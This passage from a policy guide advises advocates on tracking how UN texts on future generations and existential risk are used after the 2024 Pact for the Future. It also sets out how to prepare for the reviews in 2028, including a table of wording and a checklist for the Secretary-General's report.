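In the report, the Secretary-General promised to finish procedures for responding to complex global shocks by December 2025, in line with the Pact, and to publish a second risk report by December 2026. Advocates can check both promises. A second survey could also ask whether each risk could kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone.

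The other document is a catalogue of hazards that the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR, publishes with the International Science Council. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) describes the latest revision, which involved 330 authors and reviewers. The revised catalogue lists 281 hazards in eight groups, including biological, technological and extraterrestrial hazards. It groups them by cause and has no group for hazards that could become global catastrophes.

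Governments can use this catalogue in disaster strategies, records of losses, regulations and investment decisions, according to PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025). Existential risk appears in UNDRR's background papers, such as its 2023 briefing note and the review by Sundaram and Mani, but not in the headings of its main reference work. An advocate would only need a line added to each profile on the event's worst plausible scale and how it could spread, not a new group of "existential hazards".

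### Keeping a record of later uses

An advocate learns very little from counting how often a phrase appears. In the United Nations text of the Declaration, "future generations" appears 24 times below the title: eight times in the preamble, four in the guiding principles, four in the commitments and eight in the actions. Only two of the 24 are in a clause with a deadline, and both are in paragraph 32(b), which schedules the review meeting. The phrase was also common long before 2024.

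A more useful record takes a few days' work each January, after the Assembly's busiest months:

1. Search the year's resolutions for "Declaration on Future Generations", "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". Search separately for "future generations", and compare the total with the last full session before the summit.
2. Note whether each use is preambular or operative. For an operative use, copy the verb, the person or body that must act, the deadline and any money.
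3. Check whether the meaning has changed. "Future generations" may now mean young people, and "existential risk" may mean a threat to one government.
4. Check whether any delegation asked for a separate vote on the paragraph. The voting record will name the governments that object to the phrase.
5. Put distorted uses in a separate list, with the original wording beside the new version.

The table applies this method to the three parts of resolution 79/1, which states adopted in September 2024, and to three later documents. Because the later documents are not Assembly resolutions, the table is only a trial of the method and cannot show a trend.

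| Text | Wording | Place | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future, opening | "catastrophic and existential risks" | Preambular | No definition and no task |
| Declaration, paragraph 32(b) | "future generations" | Operative: "Decide" | A meeting in the 2028–29 session |
| Global Digital Compact | "new risks for humanity" | Near the start | No duty, and the AI section does not repeat it |
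| International Court of Justice opinion, 2025 | "interests of future generations" | Legal reasoning | A guide to interpreting existing duties |
| UN Global Risk Report | "We owe it to future generations" | Preface | None |
| New Delhi AI declaration, 2026 | "that future generations will inherit" | Preambular | None |

So far, most distortions of the Declaration have been exaggerations by its supporters. Eco-Business reported that states had acknowledged the need to consider the "rights" of future generations and had recommended an envoy. The states had agreed on "needs and interests" and had only taken note of a proposal for an envoy. Even the UN's tracker describes the envoy clause as an action that "supports the creation" of the post. These exaggerations are not the harmful misuse that critics fear, but they are worth correcting. A delegation that discovers one will trust the next claim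 less, and may resist the same wording in future because supporters seem to read so much into it.

### Preparing for the reviews in 2028

States have scheduled two reviews for the Assembly's eighty-third session, which begins in September 2028 and lasts a year. Heads of state and government will review the Pact's overall implementation at the beginning of the session. An "inclusive high-level plenary meeting" will review the Declaration during the session, with a report from the Secretary-General. Tilbury expects this meeting at the start of the session as well, but the Declaration would also allow it in the spring of 2029.

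Only the Pact mentions existential risks, so its review is the place to ask governments what they have done about those risks. At the Declaration's review, the best starting point is paragraph 27, in which states promised to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". Advocates can ask each government how much it has invested and whether its plans cover anything worse than Covid-19.

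The clauses that schedule the reviews do not mention a negotiated outcome. States will have to decide beforehand whether to negotiate one, and for the 2024 summit they decided two years ahead. A new declaration could improve the wording, but it would also give every government a chance to weaken that wording. A short decision that sets the date of the next review and leaves the 2024 text unchanged would be safer. Without such a decision, the follow-up ends with this session, because states asked for only one report and one meeting.

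Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will present the report. Officials will probably write most of it in the first half of 2028, and an advocate should have the following ready by the end of 2027:

- The record of later uses, with a one-page summary.
- A few documented cases in which a government cited the Declaration and changed a decision as a result. If there are none, the report ought to say so.
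- One paragraph for the report that defines global catastrophic risk, states that it includes human extinction, and lists what governments have done under paragraph 27.
- A sponsor for the follow-up decision, most likely from the Group of Friends.
- A position on the envoy. If the post is still vacant, the choice is between a proper request with money attached and letting the idea go.

If there is time for only one of these, it should be the follow-up decision rather than the envoy. The decision requires no new post, and a further report would keep officials working on the subject after the meeting. The request could be a single sentence: "We request the Secretary-General to report in 2033 on the implementation of this Declaration, including on global catastrophic risks."
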